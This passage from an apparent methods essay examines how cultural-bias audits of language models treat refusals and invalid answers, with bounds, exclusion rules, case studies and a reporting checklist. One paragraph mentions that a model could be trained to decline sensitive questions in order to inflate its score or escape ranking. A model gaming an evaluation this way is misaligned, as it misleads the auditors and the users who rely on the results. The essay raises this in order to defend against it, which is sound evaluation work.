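A response can name several places, so each missing response could have added more than one own-country reference. For Command R to match GPT-4o mini, its 4,815 missing responses would have had to average 2.3 such references each. Its valid responses averaged 0.5, so the conclusion is safe in practice.

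Missing answers matter more in comparisons between languages. The published column that counts missing responses as own-country references is in effect the upper bound on the own-country share. That share could be anywhere from 51% to 82% for Hausa, but only from 56% to 58% for French, so the data can't show which language draws more own-country references.

### What existing rules assume

Few audits calculate bounds. Most follow one of the rules below, often without discussing what it assumes.

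| Rule | Assumption | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Score valid answers only | Missing answers would have resembled the valid ones | Models that decline where they would have done badly |
| Count missing answers as failures | A missing answer is worth no more than a wrong one | Models that always answer, including those that guess |
| Drop every question that any model refused | The models would compare in the same way on the dropped questions | Models that would have done worse on those questions |
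| Drop models below a cut-off | Missing answers don't matter above the cut-off | Models just above it, and poor models whose results disappear |
| Drop a country or language | The remaining ones can stand in for it | Models that serve it badly |
| Leave a result undefined when valid answers are few | Readers will not mistake the gap for a good or neutral result | Models whose undefined results would have been poor |

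**Dropping questions.** *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, the European Social Survey study, dropped the eight questions that at least one model never answered. It also published each model's score on all the questions it answered, so readers can see how dropping questions changed the scores. The table shows six of the models. A higher score means closer agreement with European respondents.

| Model | Questions answered | Score on all questions it answered | Score on the 45 common questions |
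|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48 | 0.746 | 0.745 |
| Mistral Large | 53 | 0.717 | 0.708 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46 | 0.695 | 0.699 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 53 | 0.632 | 0.608 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (high reasoning) | 53 | 0.614 | 0.584 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51 | 0.609 | 0.591 |

The top six of the ten models keep their order, so the broad ranking holds. Lower down, GPT-5.2 rises from ninth to seventh, past both versions of Mistral Medium 3.5. Mistral Large's lead over Sonnet 4.5 shrinks from 0.022 to 0.009. Scores fell most for models that answered everything, because they agreed with Europeans unusually often on the eight dropped questions. Sonnet 4.5's score fell less because it had skipped seven of the eight.

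The common set still contains missing answers, because a question stays in it if each model answers it at least once in 20 calls. Opus 4.7 gave no valid answer in 11.8% of its calls on the common questions. The set depends partly on chance. When the study redrew each model's answers at random from its 20 calls, refusals included, the number of common questions varied between 41 and 45.

The usual margin of error leaves out most of the uncertainty in a model's score. When the study resampled only the human respondents, DeepSeek V4's score had a 95% interval of 0.6079 to 0.6088. When it resampled the model's answers as well, the interval was 0.594 to 0.650, about 60 times as wide. Much of that increase probably came from inconsistent answers, since DeepSeek's most common answer changed on 23 of the 45 questions. The differences between social groups, averaged over the models, stayed stable.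 The study's claim that models agree more with richer and better-educated Europeans is therefore better supported than any single model's score.

**Dropping models or countries.** An auditor sometimes has to drop a model, as when Nguyen and Ahmad could not place two models on the cultural map. But dropping a country can raise a model's score. Suppose a model answers 70% of all questions correctly in each of nine countries and 20% in a tenth, where it mostly refuses. Its average is 65% with the tenth country and 70% without it. If the auditor chose which countries to drop after a pilot run with one weak model, the audit also loses a country where better models might have answered normally.

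**Leaving a result undefined.** Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, gave six models a 36-item questionnaire on moral attitudes. Each model answered it 50 times as a person from each of 19 countries. For every model and item, Münker tested whether the answers differed between countries by more than chance would explain. Of the 216 tests, 14 have no result, including 13 for Llama 3.3 70B.

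The caption of the paper's results table attributes the gaps for Llama to a lack of valid responses, but the text attributes them to a lack of variation in the responses. If too few responses were valid, we can't tell whether Llama distinguishes between countries on those items. If Llama gave the same answer for every country, the test failed because there was no variation to analyse, and the gaps are strong evidence for Münker's main conclusion that models flatten moral differences. The gaps include all six items about caring for others. A model might well give the top rating every time to one of these, "Caring for people who have suffered is an important virtue".

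The comparison between models depends on why Llama's 13 missing results are missing. Llama's answers differed significantly between countries in 21 of the 23 tests with a result (91%), and Qwen 2.5 72B's did in 33 of 36 (92%), so the two models look nearly equal. But if the missing results mean that Llama gave identical answers for every country, its figure falls to 21 of 36, or 58%. If all 13 would have been significant, it rises to 34 of 36, or 94%. We therefore can't tell from the published results which model distinguishes between countries more often. A separate code for each cause of a missing result would have prevented this ambiguity.

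In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) asked four models to predict how real people had answered the World Values Survey and the US General Social Survey, given each person's characteristics, such as age, sex and education. For comparison, Chen and colleagues built a lookup table that predicts the most common answer among people with the same characteristics.

In one version of the task, models had to return a probability for every answer option in a strict data format. Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B always did. The other two models often failed, so Chen and colleagues calculated their accuracy with and without the invalid outputs.

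| Model and survey | Invalid outputs | Accuracy on valid outputs | Accuracy with invalid outputs counted as wrong | Lookup table's accuracy on the full sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, General Social Survey | 57% | 51% | 22% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, World Values Survey | 85% | 18% | 3% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, World Values Survey | 40% | 27% | 16% | 39% |

The lookup table wins under both accountings, and Chen and colleagues correctly conclude that their result is robust to either. The first accounting treats the missing predictions as being as accurate as the valid ones, and the second counts them all as wrong. Neither covers the case where the missing predictions would have been more accurate than the valid ones. If all of them had been correct, Haiku would have reached its upper bound of 16% + 40% = 56%, well above the lookup table.

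To match the lookup table, Haiku would have needed 57% of its missing predictions to be right, which is hard to believe when only 27% of its valid ones were. Llama 3.1 8B on the General Social Survey would have needed 65%, and 51% of its valid predictions were right, so a match is also unlikely, but less so. Counting an unusable output as a failure is reasonable anyway for a tool meant to replace survey respondents, because the user gets no prediction.

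Chen and colleagues also flag results from these three combinations with the words "interpret with caution". One flagged result shows why the warning is needed. Their stereotyping index measures how much more strongly a person's group predicts the answer in the model than in real life. The highest value in their main table, 0.376 for Llama 3.1 8B on the World Values Survey, rests on a single combination of question and group. The unflagged values for that survey range from 0.030 to 0.136, and each rests on at least 28 combinations. Chen and colleagues keep the flagged numbers in the table but leave unreliable bars out of the chart, marking the gap so readers can still see that the model took part.

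### When a filter gives each model its own set of prompts

Applying the same exclusion rule to every model can still produce an unequal comparison. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, studied 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a particular language. They asked models politically sensitive questions about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the local language. A judge model then selected the more favourable of the two responses. The local-language response was more often the favourable one in countries with less media freedom.

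Waight and colleagues sent refusals to the judge like any other response. The 2026 update on their project's website, *Cross-National Audit*, covers newer models and instead excludes a prompt from a model's score if the model refused it in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the prompts and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. With about 135 prompts for each of the 37 countries, that leaves roughly 3,300 for DeepSeek and 4,900 for GPT-5.5. The two models' scores are therefore based on different sets of prompts, and DeepSeek's set lacks the prompts it was most likely to refuse.

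If the local-language response were more favourable to the government in 60% of each model's remaining comparisons, the bounds would be 58.5% and 61% for GPT-5.5, but 40% and 73% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's missing responses could therefore reverse its apparent tendency to favour the government more in the local language.

Scoring refusals has a drawback too, because it combines what a model says with whether it answers. If a model criticises a president in English but declines to discuss him in the local language, a judge may well rate the refusal as more favourable. Excluding the prompt avoids this, but it also removes a case in which the language made a large difference. The two-channel audit described earlier would keep both kinds of information by reporting refusal rates for each language alongside the favourability of the remaining answers.

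Refusal detection and judging also affect the comparison. The filter searches for refusal phrases in Chinese and English, so it can catch refusals in other languages only if it searches their translations. One judge model assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro, while a panel of six assessed GPT-5.5.

The pattern across countries is much more secure than any ranking of these two models. Messing, who co-authored the original paper and built the website, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government responses in current models, and concludes that the core findings hold. The pattern appeared both when refusals were counted and when they were not, although the models changed at the same time. Rerunning the published code with the filter switched off would separate the two effects.

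The existing data also allow a fairer comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. Even if the two models never refused the same prompt, the share of prompts that both answered is at least 100% − 33.6% − 2.5% = 63.9%. An auditor could compare the models on those prompts, using the same judges, and report the refusals separately.

### Objections to bounds, cut-offs and exclusion

Worst-case bounds are often too wide to be useful. A model that leaves 30% of prompts unanswered has a 30-point range, which will overlap with the ranges of most other models. The extremes may also be implausible. The upper bound for Japan, for example, assumes that every missing answer would have named Japan.

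Instead of using the extremes, an auditor can assume that the missing answers would have had the property at a rate within k points of the rate s among valid answers. The share across all answers then lies between s − k(1 − v) and s + k(1 − v), where v is the fraction of answers that are valid. In the CROQ data, Claude made 69.5 own-country references per 100 valid answers and Llama 67.5. Claude stays ahead as long as k is below about 22 points for both models. If a larger gap between missing and valid answers is plausible, the order is unknown.

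Auditors can also use facts about the survey to narrow the bounds. Sonnet 4.5 answered 46 of the 53 European questions. If each question counts equally and the seven missing scores could be anything from 0 to 1, its overall score lies between 0.60 and 0.74. This range is wider than necessary because no answer fully agrees or fully disagrees with every respondent. For each refused question, auditors can calculate the score that each possible answer would have earned, then use the lowest and highest scores instead of 0 and 1.

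Weighting is another way to let each language's valid answers stand in for its missing ones. The auditor weights each valid answer by 1 divided by the validity rate of its language, or of another group the prompt belongs to. In the CROQ data, a valid answer in German would get a weight of 1.01 and one in Hausa a weight of 1.45, which restores each language to its original share of the prompts. This gives a single figure instead of a range, but it still assumes that answers are missing at random within each language. It can't help where a group has no valid answers, and a group with very few gets large weights that make the result unstable.

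A common-item subset, such as the 45 European questions, gives every model the same questions, but the result applies only to those questions. Choosing a separate subset for each pair of models drops fewer questions than using one subset for all ten. But because each pair is then compared on different questions, the results can be circular, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A.

Cut-offs can be criticized as arbitrary. Nothing important changes at 90%, and an auditor who picks the number after seeing the results can remove an inconvenient model. The formula 1/(1 + d) ties the threshold to the gap d, but it gives a different threshold for each comparison. An auditor who needs a single threshold can base it on the smallest gap worth reporting and fix it before collecting any responses. If that gap is 10 points, the auditor would flag models below 91%, or below 95% with 1,000 prompts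 per model. The auditor should then check the bounds for each flagged model, since a large gap may still survive.

The most serious objection to excluding models is that it hides the ones that refuse most. If a model performs badly on sensitive questions, its developer could train it to decline them, which could raise the model's published score or keep it out of the ranking. Auditors can remove that incentive by keeping every model in the table. For a model that fails the test, they would report a validity rate, a refusal rate and bounds, but no rank.

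### A reporting checklist

Chen and colleagues include invalid and refusal rates in their own list of things to report. For a cultural audit, a fuller list would be:

- the number of prompts sent, valid answers, refusals and other invalid responses for each model, on the first attempt
- the validity rate for each language, country or topic, or at least the lowest one
- the rule for recognising a valid answer, and its error rate in a hand-checked sample
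- the share of all prompts, the share of valid answers and the worst-case bounds
- every question, country or model that the auditor dropped, the reason, and the result with it restored where possible
- the threshold for flagging a model, and whether the auditor set it before seeing the results

The table below applies the numerical items to an invented audit, which sends 100 open-ended prompts in each of ten languages to three models and measures how often they name Japan. Before starting, the auditor decided to flag any model with a validity rate below 91%.

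| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Valid answers | 970 | 940 | 700 |
| Refusals | 20 | 50 | 240 |
| Other invalid responses | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Validity rate | 97% | 94% | 70% |
| Lowest validity rate in any language | 94% | 81% | 35% |
| Answers naming Japan | 485 | 376 | 322 |
| Share of all prompts | 48.5% | 37.6% | 32.2% |
| Share of valid answers | 50% | 40% | 46% |
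| Worst-case bounds | 48.5%–51.5% | 37.6%–43.6% | 32.2%–62.2% |
| Flagged | No | No | Yes |

Model A names Japan more often than Model B. Its lower bound exceeds B's upper bound by 4.9 points, slightly more than the 4.4 points needed to allow for sampling error. Model C ranks second when the rate is calculated over valid answers but last when it is calculated over all prompts, and the range between its bounds contains the ranges of both other models. The auditor should therefore publish C's figures without a rank and first examine the language in which C answered only 35 of 100 prompts.
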